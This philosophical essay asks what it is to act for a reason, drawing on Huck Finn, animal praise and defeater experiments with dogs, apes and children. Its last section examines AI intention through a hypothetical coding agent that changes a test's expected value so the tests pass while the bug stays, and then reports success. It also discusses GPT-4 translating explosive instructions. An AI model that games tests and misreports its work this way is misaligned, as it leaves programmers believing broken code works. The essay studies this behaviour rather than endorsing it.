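Huck's belief that lying for Jim is wrong on the whole makes him a counterexample to the claim that an agent must think her action right, but not to the weaker claim that she must take some fact to favour it. He could still take their friendship to count in favour of lying, since people often see something in favour of what they think they shouldn't do, such as eating cake on a diet. He would be a counterexample to the weaker claim only if nothing about Jim seemed to him to count in favour of lying. Arpaly's account gives some support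 to this reading, since she thinks that Huck has been taking in evidence that Jim is a person like him without ever reflecting on it. But if an agent can also take a fact to favour an action without reflecting on it, Huck may meet even the weaker requirement.

The competence account describes Huck fairly well. His beliefs about what he ought to do are dreadful, but when he faces the men, he is sensitive to what Jim's situation calls for. It is less clear how far this competence extends. If he would have handed over a stranger without hesitation, he can respond well to a friend's needs but not yet to those of people in general.

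### Must we also praise a cat?

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, argue that philosophers who praise Huck on Arpaly's grounds have to praise some animals too. They start from the principle that someone is praiseworthy for an action if and only if it is the right thing to do and the reasons why it is right are also the reasons why she did it. They find this principle in the work of Arpaly and Julia Markovits.

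Borchert and Dewey's main example is Scarlett, a cat who rescued her five kittens from a burning building and was left covered in burns and unable to open her eyes. The fact that the kittens would otherwise have been hurt or killed explains why it was right to save them. Borchert and Dewey think the same fact explains why Scarlett saved them, which would make her praiseworthy by the principle.

Arpaly resists this conclusion. She allows that a dog may act for reasons, but doubts that its mind can grasp or track things like increasing utility, respecting persons or even friendship. She compares blaming a dog for ignoring moral reasons to calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler. Borchert and Dewey answer that a cat can at least track pain, which is morally relevant. If Arpaly requires the cat to think of pain under some special moral concept, they argue, she is asking for a kind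 of intellectual achievement that she didn't ask of Huck.

Many people will find it absurd to praise a cat in this way. Borchert and Dewey reply that being praiseworthy is different from being someone we ought to praise. A reader can admire a woman who died a thousand years ago without being able to thank her. They also deny that we would have to blame lions for killing cubs. It is often unclear what a wild animal ought to have done, and people can be blameworthy for failing to respond to a reason, so blame doesn't simply mirror praise.

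A Kantian can avoid the conclusion by refusing to praise Huck. Borchert and Dewey admit that they have little to say to someone who does this. But the Kantian must then also refuse to praise a parent who thinks she ought to be cold towards her child but is warm and attentive in spite of herself. That parent seems to deserve some credit.

Another reply, with fewer drawbacks, is to add a condition about what the agent is able to do. Huck never thinks that he is right to protect Jim, but he could come to think so, whereas Scarlett couldn't come to think this about protecting her kittens. Borchert and Dewey say that a demanding condition would exclude Huck as well. This one doesn't, because it requires only that he have the ability, not that he use it. They could fairly ask why the ability should matter if it played no part in what he did. McDowell faces the same difficulty over unused abilities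 to step back.

One can also agree that moral behaviour requires no moral concepts and still doubt that animals are capable of it. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Sorell thinks that the agent must act for certain kinds of reason, and that these must actually produce the behaviour. Rowlands accepts this standard and thinks that some animals meet it. They disagree about what moves the animals, and Borchert and Dewey's principle doesn't settle that. The kittens' danger could explain why Scarlett went in even if it wasn't her motivating reason. Perhaps it made them cry, and she went in because of the crying.

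Borchert and Dewey deny that Scarlett acted just on instinct. Psychologists used that word for fixed, inherited patterns of movement, and a burning building is a new and complicated situation. More generally, Borchert and Dewey think we should prefer the explanation that makes the most sense of a creature's behaviour, given the limits of its mind, since any behaviour is compatible with endless explanations. This may be a sensible policy, but it doesn't settle which of several reasonable-looking explanations is true of Scarlett. Nobody saw what she did inside, and they say they use her story as an illustration, not as evidence.

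One could test what moves a mother cat to rescue her kittens by playing a recording of kittens crying. The recording might fool her, but it might fool a human mother too, so the important evidence would be what she did after finding the loudspeaker. If she carried off the loudspeaker and left behind a silent kitten in danger nearby, the crying would be what moved her. The kitten's danger would explain only why it is usually good that crying has this effect.

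## Whether animals can judge their own evidence

If a mother cat traces the crying of kittens to a loudspeaker, the crying gives her no reason to think that a kitten is in trouble nearby. But finding the loudspeaker doesn't show that her kittens are safe, either. An animal that could understand this might already be judging its own evidence, which sceptics say no animal can do.

Philosophers use the term "defeater" for evidence that should make someone give up a belief or hold it less firmly. Suppose a man believes it is raining in town because a radio weather reporter said so. If he drives into town and finds dry streets under a clear sky, he has an overriding defeater, which is evidence that his belief is false. If he learns instead that the reporter makes up her reports, he has an undermining defeater, which is evidence that his ground for the belief is bad. He should then stop relying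 on her report, but he has no reason to believe it is dry, since she could be right by luck. He should also ignore her report tomorrow, whereas the dry streets might only show that a good reporter had made a mistake.

Hofmann distinguishes three ways a ground can be bad. The reporter's word may not be a good reason to believe anything about the weather. The man may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it, like a detective who realises that he was too sleepy to think straight. Or he may never have had the ground, perhaps because he only dreamed that he heard the broadcast.

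### An argument that responding to reasons takes the concept of belief

Hofmann uses undermining defeaters to construct an argument for the sophistication requirement, which he then criticises. Its main steps are:

1. A creature that can respond to reasons can give up a belief because of undermining evidence.
2. Giving up a belief because of undermining evidence takes the concepts of belief and of a reason.
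3. So a creature that can respond to reasons has the concepts of belief and of a reason.

If this is right, a one-year-old who crawls to the door when she hears a key isn't responding to a reason, because she doesn't yet have the concept of belief. The first step will appeal to anyone who thinks a creature must have all the abilities that make up rationality or none of them. The second is plausible because the news about the reporter isn't about the rain, so the man has to recognize that it affects the support for his belief about the rain. It is hard to see how he could do that without some idea of what a belief is.

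Hofmann rejects the first step on the grounds that beliefs are for guiding action, and a creature can act rationally only if it has beliefs that rest on reasons. A creature that can form well-supported beliefs could therefore act rationally even if it couldn't discard badly supported ones, although it would do better with both abilities. The ability to discard beliefs would not be enough by itself, because the creature would never have a well-supported belief to act on.

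Such a creature could still give up some of its beliefs. Hofmann imagines Liz, who hears the doorbell while she is on the phone and believes that someone is at the door now. She doesn't need a further reason to drop this belief an hour later, because it was only about that moment. Shahid also hears the bell and believes someone is there, but he opens the door and sees nobody. Seeing nobody is an overriding defeater, which is enough to make him give up his belief. Hofmann admits that his account of Liz is controversial, but he thinks small children have many beliefs like hers.

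These cases show that a creature could manage without responding to undermining evidence, but it is less clear that its beliefs would be responses to reasons. Suppose the man learns that the reporter makes everything up, has no other evidence, and remains just as sure that it is raining. We might suspect that her report was never his reason. Hofmann's account of believing for a reason, which he borrows from Lord and Sylvan, seems to support this suspicion. It requires a competence to revise a belief when the reason for it stops being good enough, and undermining evidence is often how someone learns that a reason isn't good enough.

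So a lot depends on Hofmann's doubts about the second step. He imagines a child who uses a thermometer to tell whether something is too hot to touch. The thermometer is unreliable when a red light is on. In principle, the child could be disposed to stop relying on it then, without having any idea of what a belief is. Hofmann therefore thinks the second step is probably false.

He also thinks that an ordinary child would find it very hard to acquire this disposition without the concept of belief. If a parent tells her to ignore the thermometer when the light is on, she may think the temperature must differ from what the thermometer shows, and so treat the light as an overriding defeater. Trial and error could mislead her in the same way. An experimenter would also have trouble telling what she had learned, because a child who has stopped relying on the thermometer and a child who believes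 the opposite of what it shows may both leave a hot pan alone.

### Reflection without language

Melis and Monsó use undermining defeaters to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. For the sake of argument, they accept the sceptic's strict standard of reflective responsiveness. An animal that distrusts information because it comes from an unreliable source would meet this standard, because it would be treating the information as evidence and assessing it. Melis and Monsó need only one species without language that can do this, whereas Hofmann's argument requires the ability in every creature that responds to reasons.

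They have to reject at least part of the second step of Hofmann's argument. They say the thought "this source is unreliable" is about a source and the evidence it provides, so an animal could have it without thinking about its own thoughts.

An animal may stop following a source that has misled it without judging the source to be unreliable. A dog that keeps finding nothing where a person points could get frustrated and lose interest. It would need only to think, each time, that there is no food here. Melis and Monsó suggest watching the animal the first time it meets the same source in a new setting. If it immediately refuses to follow that source, but follows a reliable one in a similar new setting, it seems to have drawn a conclusion about the misleading source.

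This conclusion may not be about evidence, however. The dog might believe that food is no more likely to be where that man points than anywhere else. This is a belief about a man and some food, just as "the bus is often late" is a belief about a bus. A broader belief, that nothing the man does is related to where the food is, would make the dog cautious in new settings too. Melis and Monsó could reply that a creature that uses such a broad belief to decide which signs to follow is in effect judging the man to be unreliable. That reply is fair if a competence is enough for responding to a fact as a reason, but less convincing if Alvarez is right that this requires normative thinking.

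### Vervet monkeys and false alarms

None of the experiments that Melis and Monsó discuss was designed to test for undermining defeaters. The earliest is Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's 1988 study of what vervet monkeys' calls mean. Vervets make a "wrr" sound when they see another group of vervets. If the encounter turns aggressive, females often make a different call, a "chutter". Cheney and Seyfarth hid loudspeakers and repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when there was no other group around. The listeners learned to pay little attention to that monkey's wrrs, but still responded fully to wrrs from others. When they heard the same monkey's chutter, they dismissed that fairly quickly too.

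Melis and Monsó think the listeners may have judged the monkey unreliable and applied this judgement to a new call, the chutter. They acknowledge that the listeners paid less attention to the chutter but didn't ignore it from the start.

It is also debatable whether the chutter counts as a new setting. Both calls indicate that another group is nearby, which is the usual explanation for why the monkeys treated them alike. A man who has learned to ignore a reporter's warnings of rain will probably ignore her warnings of a downpour, even if he has no view about her reliability on other subjects. If the listeners distrusted the caller in general, their response to its leopard alarm should also change, whereas if they had learned only that its calls about other groups are unreliable, they should still run when they hear that alarm.

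### Dogs and a misleading pointer

Dogs usually look for food where a person points. In *Do dogs follow behavioral cues from an unreliable human?* (2014), Akiko Takaoka and colleagues asked whether pet dogs do this automatically or take account of how reliable the person has been. The experiment had three phases, each with food in one of two containers:

1. The experimenter pointed to the container with the food.
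2. The experimenter showed the dogs what was in both containers and pointed to the empty one.
3. The experimenter pointed to the container with the food again.

The dogs tended to follow the pointing in the first phase but not in the third. They might have been tired of the game by then, so in a second experiment a new person did the pointing in the third phase. This time the dogs tended to follow it. According to My Modern Met's *Study Finds That Dogs Can Tell if Someone Is Untrustworthy*, 34 dogs took part. Melis and Monsó say the dogs could have thought that one informant was unreliable and the other was not, and they report that a 2017 study found something similar in great apes.

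Niederl and Virányi have a simpler explanation. Whenever the experimenter pointed to an empty container, the dogs found no food where the pointing had led them to expect it, which gave them an overriding defeater. These disappointments could have weakened the association between that person's pointing and food. The dogs had no such history with the new person, so they followed her pointing, as dogs generally do with people. This accounts for both experiments without assuming that the dogs judged anyone's reliability.

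Niederl and Virányi think the difficulty is more general, and they call it the Acquisition Problem. An animal has to find out somehow that a source is unreliable. If the source itself repeatedly misleads the animal, that experience could teach it that the source is unreliable, but it could also produce a simple association. We then can't tell from the experiment which of the two happened, especially if the test involves the same person, gesture and reward as the training.

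People usually learn this way too. Someone may learn that a friend is bad at predicting the weather by getting wet several times. So Niederl and Virányi don't rule out that repeated disappointment can lead to a judgement about reliability, and they don't claim that the simpler explanation is true. They follow Fitzpatrick's principle that we shouldn't prefer a simpler or a more complex explanation of an animal's behaviour unless the evidence favours it.

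### A direct test with dogs, pigs and two-year-olds

In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), including Melis and Virányi, directly tested whether animals and very young children respond to undermining defeaters. They tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. The children were old enough to walk and search for a reward but too young to explain their reasons. The team included pigs partly because people have bred dogs for so long that dogs might have acquired some human-like abilities.

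Each participant watched two people indicate where a reward was by performing an action at one of two screens. One person was always right, and the other was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Both people started with one action and later switched to a second and then a third, from among crouching, lifting something and making a sound.

The crucial test came when the unreliable person first used a new action. A participant that had only learned to distrust her crouching might still follow her when she made a sound. One that had judged the person herself to be unreliable should hesitate, but should follow the reliable person's new action as readily as before. Blakey and colleagues expected this of the children, the dogs and the pigs, but all three groups were no less willing to follow the unreliable person than the reliable one. They did follow people less in later trials.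 The team suggests that they might have become uncertain or acquired an undermining defeater that they applied to both people, though losing interest would have the same effect.

This result doesn't rule out that dogs can judge a source. The participants had to keep track of two people and three actions, and the unreliable person still led them to the reward half the time. The result is also hard to explain on Niederl and Virányi's account of the earlier dog experiment. If dogs readily associate a particular person with disappointment, the dogs here should have followed the unreliable person less. Perhaps the association weakens when disappointment and success alternate. The title of a related study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, suggests that adults respond differently to unreliable sources when the evidence against them is strong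 enough.

Older children have done better with a bigger change of setting. In a study by Celeste Kidd and colleagues that Blakey and colleagues describe, a researcher either kept or broke promises to children aged three to five. She then offered them a treat now or a better one if they waited. The children who had seen her keep her promises waited longer. Her earlier promises had been about something else, so this looks more like a judgement of the researcher. A child could still have become generally discouraged, but that discouragement would have to carry over from one activity to another.

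### Grapes behind lenses

Some undermining defeaters concern the creature's own senses. If a woman learns that she is looking at a fish through a magnifying glass, she loses her reason for thinking that the fish is large. Carla Krachun and colleagues (2016) tested chimpanzees for something similar. They put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large, and let the chimpanzees choose. Melis and Monsó report that every chimpanzee passed by choosing the large grape that looked small.

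Results were less consistent in two further tests, which only some of the chimpanzees passed. In one, the chimpanzees chose between a group of grapes and another group that looked more numerous because it was next to a mirror. In the other, coloured filters changed how boxes looked. Krachun and colleagues think the mirror test made it harder for the chimpanzees to pay attention because it took longer to set up. The chimpanzees may also have cared more about getting a big grape than about getting several.

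Melis and Monsó think that the chimpanzees that passed were guided by a thought such as "the grape only seems small". A chimpanzee that thinks this is judging its own evidence to be misleading, so on this interpretation the chimpanzees met the strict standard.

Niederl and Virányi point out that the chimpanzees chose badly a few times before they switched. In their view, the chimpanzees could have learned a simple rule from those mistakes: avoid the large-looking grape whenever the grapes are in the boxes, because choosing it always gets the smaller one.

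This rule may not be simple for a chimpanzee. Sheba kept pointing at the larger pile of candies even though doing so always got her the smaller one, and Krachun and colleagues note that chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules. Niederl and Virányi argue that their rule differs from the ones chimpanzees find hard because it only tells the animal to avoid something in a particular place, but the chimpanzee must still turn down the grape that looks better. If chimpanzees learned to do this quickly with lenses and very slowly without them, it would be reasonable to think they understood something about the lenses.

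### When two views of a reward conflict

Sometimes it isn't clear whether to trust old or new evidence. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) put 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds in this position. They showed each participant two rewards in boxes with windows. After the participant chose the reward that looked bigger, the experimenters turned the boxes to reveal a second window in each. In some trials, the rewards looked the same as before. In others, lenses made the unchosen reward look bigger. The participant could then look into the boxes from above before making a final choice.

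Participants looked inside more often when the two views conflicted (χ² = 16.095, *p* < 0.0001). The apes and five-year-olds seem to account for this difference, because the three-year-olds looked slightly more often when the views agreed. However, the groups did not differ significantly in this respect (χ² = 6.86, *p* = 0.334), so the main result is for the three groups combined.

In a second study, each participant saw the experimenter put a reward in one box and then a partner choose the other. The experimenters had secretly let the partner see a reward there. Children of both ages looked inside more often after a disagreement, but the apes hardly did. When the apes had no information of their own, they followed a partner's choice 63 percent of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring their partners.

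O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes in the first study were checking the reasons for their beliefs. When the views conflicted, participants were more likely to look first in the box that the latest view did *not* favour (*z* = 7.93, *p* < 0.0001). This suggests that they still had their earlier belief in mind, which counts against the objection that an ape might have considered only the latest view and found it confusing.

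Another objection is that conflict makes an animal hesitate, and that the animal has learned to look for more information when it hesitates. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that the participants looked exactly where the answer was, rather than searching at random. But every participant had first gone through practice trials in which looking inside the boxes was the only way to find out what was in them. An ape that had learned to look in the boxes whenever it was unsure would also look in the right place.

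The second view gave the apes overriding evidence, since it suggested that the other reward was bigger. Melis and Monsó accept that an ape could weigh the two views without thinking about evidence, but they still think that checking before settling on a belief is a step towards reflection.

Apes also seem to know when they are guessing. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose a cup, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted the smaller reward more often when they hadn't been able to see where the food went. To do this, they may only need to feel less sure, without judging that their evidence is poor. Similarly, a man can feel unsure about a reporter because she speaks hesitantly, without knowing that this is the reason.

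When Jones and Call showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, the chimpanzees changed their choices accordingly. This looks like reasoning that the food is in one cup or the other, isn't in this one, and so must be in that one. Some sceptics doubt that creatures without language can reason like this, because many children struggle with "or" until they are about three. Melis and Monsó reply that revising a belief doesn't require such reasoning. The animal has to go from thinking that something is so to thinking that it isn't, but it needn't consider both possibilities at the same time. Children of about two can deny that something is so.

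### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The best evidence so far comes from five experiments on Ngamba Island in Uganda. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds only when new evidence is good enough. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*, between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each experiment.

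In the first experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, the experimenters hid food in one of two containers. Each chimpanzee got evidence for one container and chose, then got evidence for the other and chose again. Seeing the food in a container was strong evidence, and hearing something rattle in it was weak evidence. The 15 chimpanzees were more likely to switch containers when the weak evidence came first (χ² = 14.03, *p* < .001), and a second experiment had a similar result (χ² = 20.52, *p* < .001).

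Schleihauf and colleagues found that the chimpanzees' behaviour matched a formal model of rational belief revision. The chimpanzees weren't just following the latest evidence or sticking to their first choice. But a chimpanzee could behave this way if seeing food attracted it more than hearing a rattle did. It would go to the container that attracted it more, whether it saw the food or heard the rattle first, without comparing the two as evidence.

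A later experiment dealt with undermining defeaters. The abstract describes two versions, with 22 chimpanzees:

| | First evidence | Undermining condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Food seen through blurry glass | The experimenter reveals a screen with a picture of an apple on it | The experimenter reveals a transparent screen |
| Hearing | A rattling sound | The experimenter reveals a stone | The experimenter reveals a leaf |

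In each version, the chimpanzee chose the container that the first evidence supported, and could change its choice after the experimenter revealed the new object. A picture of an apple undermines the first evidence by explaining why the chimpanzee seemed to see food, and a stone does so by explaining the rattle. The clear screen doesn't weaken the earlier evidence, and neither does the leaf, since a leaf doesn't rattle. Chimpanzees switched more often in the undermining conditions (χ² = 16.27, *p* < .001), and this difference didn't depend on whether they saw or heard the evidence (χ² = 0.11, *p* = .743).

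Schleihauf thinks this experiment shows reflective responsiveness, which, as ScienceAlert quotes her, means "you're really aware why you hold certain beliefs". This is a stricter standard than Melis and Monsó's, which doesn't require awareness of one's own beliefs.

### Did the chimpanzees get undermining evidence?

Niederl and Virányi mention the 2025 study only in a footnote, where they say it "arguably" faces essentially the same complaint as the others, because it gave the chimpanzees evidence that overrides their earlier evidence and makes it irrelevant. This is right about the first two experiments, in which the new evidence favoured the other container, but it fits the picture and the stone much less well. By their own definition, an undermining defeater changes how well some evidence supports a belief, and evidence that makes an earlier observation irrelevant does that. The news that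 the reporter makes things up makes the radio report irrelevant in this way, but the dry streets don't.

The Acquisition Problem doesn't clearly apply here either. It arises when an animal learns that a source is unreliable by being misled repeatedly, but the experimenter could show a chimpanzee the stone before the chimpanzee had found a container empty. The problem would still apply if the chimpanzees had learned over many trials that a stone or a picture meant no food. To rule this out, researchers would need to check how each chimpanzee behaved the first time it saw the stone.

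On a better version of Niederl and Virányi's complaint, the chimpanzee may first believe "that thing is an apple", then lose interest in the container when it sees the picture and realises that the thing isn't an apple. The picture would then override the belief about the thing without the chimpanzee having to think about its evidence. Similarly, it might take the rattling thing to be food and then see that it is a stone. The clear screen and the leaf don't rule this out, because neither gives the chimpanzee reason to think that the thing it saw or heard isn't food.

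How often the chimpanzees switched might help decide between these explanations. A chimpanzee that had only lost its reason for choosing one container would have no more reason to choose the other, unless it had separate evidence that the other held food. Over many trials, it should choose each about equally often. If it nearly always switched, it probably took the picture or the stone to show that the first container had no food.

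The abstract also describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees disagreed with a competitor. The chimpanzees could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when they couldn't see the evidence themselves. They changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (*z* = 2.02, *p* = .043). This fits the earlier finding that apes ignored a partner who disagreed with them, because those apes had already seen where the reward went. The *p*-value is close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so a replication would be useful.

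Schleihauf doesn't think these results show that chimpanzees are just like people. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, she says that people sharpen their beliefs through discussion, because "We give and ask for reasons." A sceptic like Keil could agree with this and still deny that chimpanzees have reasons of their own. But he would be relying on strength five, the ability to state a reason, and could no longer assume that this ability and the ability to assess evidence always occur together.

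### An opaque tunnel and a watching competitor

Niederl and Virányi propose two ways to avoid the Acquisition Problem. The first is to let an animal learn from others that a source is unreliable. People do this through testimony, as when a neighbour warns the man about the weather reporter. An animal could watch how another animal responds to an informant, without following that informant itself. If it then refused to follow her, its own bad experiences with her couldn't explain the refusal. It might have picked up the other animal's dislike of her, though, so the experiment would also need to show that it ignored her advice without avoiding her.

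Niederl and Virányi's second proposal, which they think is more promising, is about action. Suppose a dog can fetch food through either of two tunnels, identical except that one is opaque. If nobody is around, the dog has no reason to prefer either. If a competitor is watching, the fact that one tunnel is opaque becomes a reason to use it, because the competitor won't see the dog inside. They call the competitor's presence a higher-order reason, meaning a fact that changes whether, or how strongly, another fact favours an action.

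The dog would learn in separate phases that the tunnels lead to food, that one tunnel is opaque, and that the experimenter competes for food. In the test, it would meet all three together for the first time. If it chose the opaque tunnel only when the experimenter was watching, and did so on its first attempt, it couldn't have learned this from being rewarded for that combination. Niederl and Virányi refer to a manuscript by Veit and Niederl that develops the test for dogs, but it was unpublished when they wrote, and they don't report any results.

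In an experiment that Melis and Monsó describe, Katja Karg and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees steal food from containers while a person competed with them. Two lids looked the same from the outside, but the chimpanzees had learned earlier that one was see-through and the other opaque. They preferred to steal from under the opaque lid. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) gave great apes experience with a screen that was either opaque or translucent, then tracked their eyes while they watched a video of a person behind such a screen. Where the apes looked depended on whether their own experience suggested that the person could see through it.

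Melis and Monsó think that a chimpanzee choosing the opaque lid judges what evidence its competitor will have, but it might only judge what the competitor can see. Chimpanzees also compete for food all their lives, so they may have learned about hiding long before the experiment. The tunnel test would have to control for earlier learning in dogs too, since a pet dog may have learned that people stop it from stealing food only when they can see it.

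A more basic worry is whether the test is about reasons, since many ordinary facts change what other facts favour. Rats in the devaluation experiments, for example, pressed a lever less once they had an aversion to the food it produced. The aversion took away their reason for pressing, so the rats too would seem to respond to a higher-order reason. Niederl and Virányi could accept this, but a sceptic who wants evidence of normative thinking in dogs is unlikely to think that those rats have already shown it.

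## What it would take for an AI system to intend something for a reason

A rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so experimenters have to infer its reasons from its behavior. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code with little supervision, will produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one. They consist of a language model, which developers first train to predict how a text continues, and software that lets the model open files and run commands.

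Suppose an invoicing program should take 10 percent off a $100 order. One of its tests checks that the answer is 90, but a bug makes the program return 100. A programmer tells a coding agent to make the program pass its tests. The agent opens the test file, changes the 90 to 100, and reports that all the tests pass.

The bug is still there, and the programmer now believes that a broken program works. It is unclear whether the agent intended any of this. To intend something is to be settled on doing it, and an agent intends it for a reason when a consideration the agent has explains why it is settled. The obvious candidate for that reason is that changing the test would make it pass. This is a bad reason, since the programmer wanted the tests to pass only as a sign that the program works. But an agent can still act for a bad reason, as Othello did.

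### Intention as what makes the difference to a choice

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, concepts or language.

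The full definition is about policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes *Y*, each in specified circumstances.
2. There is an alternative policy π′ such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with *Y* guaranteed), where EU is expected utility, the average value to the agent by its own lights.
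3. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do.

We can apply this to the coding agent with made-up numbers. Suppose passing tests are worth 10 to the agent, minus 1 for the effort of editing the test or 4 for the effort of repairing the program. Editing is then worth 9, repairing 6, and stopping 0, so the agent edits. For each outcome of editing, the table gives the values of repairing and stopping when that outcome is guaranteed. The agent intends the outcome if either value is at least 9, the value of editing.

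| Guaranteed outcome | Value of stopping | Value of repairing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| The test expects 100 | 10 | −4 | Yes |
| The effort costs 1 | −1 | 9 | Yes |
| The bug remains | 0 | −4 | No |

So the agent intends to make the tests pass, to change the test as a means to that, and to save effort. Leaving the bug in place is an unintended side effect. Ward and colleagues mean to capture only what lawyers call direct intent. The law sometimes also counts side effects as intended if the agent knew they were almost certain, and a programmer left with the bug might well want to do the same.

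What the agent intended depends on which alternatives we include. If it could only edit the test or fix the program, the tests would have passed either way, so it would have intended only to save effort. Likewise, a person could give different true answers to "Why did you edit the test instead of fixing the program?" and "Why did you edit the test instead of giving up?"

The answer also depends on what the agent values. Suppose the 10 points come from the programmer believing that the program works. If we guarantee that belief, stopping is worth 10, so the agent intends to bring the belief about. The same edit is then part of an attempt to convince the programmer of something false, whereas in the original version the false belief is only a side effect.

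What an agent intends also depends on what it believes about its situation. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, a coding agent that mistook the test file for an out-of-date copy wouldn't have intended to change the programmer's tests.

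### Inferring an intention from behaviour

We can't directly observe what a real coding agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. For example, we could give the coding agent a test that will pass whatever the agent does. If it then leaves the file alone, that is evidence that it edited the original test to make it pass. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however the situation changes, and only switches policies to gain something.

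They apply the behavioural version to an agent that learned to play a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. So getting the coin wasn't enough of a reason for it to run there, although its designers wanted it to collect coins.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple". In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added, "I already know how to make C-4", it refused to translate them. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know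 how to make a bomb.

Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned the explosive. Alternatively, the mention may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless. Either way, the experimenters changed more than the outcome they meant to fix. The same could easily happen with the coding agent, since telling it that the tests will pass anyway might also suggest that someone is watching the tests.

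Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat stops heating a room that is going to be warm anyway, so by this definition it seems to intend to warm the room. They reply that the definition suits a system better the more it resembles a rational agent. This is sensible, but someone must then decide how rational a coding agent is before relying on the result. Even then, the definition requires at most strength two, at which an agent's goal and its representation of the facts explain what it does, and the agent needn't take anything to count in favour of editing the test.

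### Searching ahead and acting out of habit

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners, AI systems that learn from rewards, have a minimal kind of agency. Some only learn to repeat whatever has been rewarded in similar situations. Others also learn a model of their environment, which they use to predict where different actions would lead before choosing one. Butlin thinks we can reasonably say that systems that choose this way act for reasons.

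A coding agent might edit a test file out of habit or because it predicts that the edit will make the tests pass, much as a rat might press a lever out of habit or to get food. The agent could have acquired the habit if its developers rewarded it for passing tests. To find out which explanation is right, we could tell the agent that a fresh copy will replace its test file before anyone runs the tests. An agent that was predicting the results of its edits would then have no reason to edit the file, but one with a habit might edit it anyway.

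Someone might object that a chess program also searches ahead, and that it seems too generous to say it moves its queen for a reason. One reply is that programmers may have written the chess program's goal and its rules for evaluating positions, whereas a reinforcement learner learns much of its behaviour from its own history. Similarly, Dretske attributed a thermostat's reasons to its engineer because the thermostat hadn't learned anything. A coding agent has learned a lot, although its developers chose what to reward.

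Leonard Dung's "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024) replaces a single test of agency with a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and how well it can act for reasons. The coding agent might score well on planning and poorly on autonomy, since it works on whatever the programmer asks for. The profile helps us compare a coding agent with a chess program or a dog. It doesn't settle whether the agent edited the test for a reason, because we would have to assess how well the agent can act for reasons to draw up its profile.

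In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring an AI system's intentionality to help decide how much human oversight it needs. They rate purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4 and take the average. A system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would score 3.2, which puts it in their second-highest level of intentionality. That might be a good reason to supervise it closely, but it would be strange to conclude that the system intended the consequences of its actions, since it couldn't foresee any. They present the scores as a governance tool that still needs testing, and don't claim to measure what is going on in a system's mind.

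### Beliefs, desires and plans in a language model

If the coding agent edited the test because it wanted the tests to pass and believed that editing would achieve this, it must have beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world, but are less sure that the models are disposed to act in the way that beliefs and desires require.

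Some evidence about representation in AI systems comes from a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. But when they trained a second program to read the model's internal activity, that program classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised games. A coding agent might likewise represent what is in a test file.

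It is harder to say whether the agent has desires. For interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires best explain. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of beliefs and desires. These agents can break a task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when it fails. On this view, the agent in the example would believe that the test expects 90, want to do what the programmer asked, and intend to carry out its current plan.

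They then give several reasons for caution. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and it may start each session without any memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on its training, its developer's instructions and the user's, which may not form a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems the weakest, because an accountant's goals at work also come from other people, and she can still intend to finish a tax return. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem, because it leaves unclear which goal the agent was pursuing when it edited the test.

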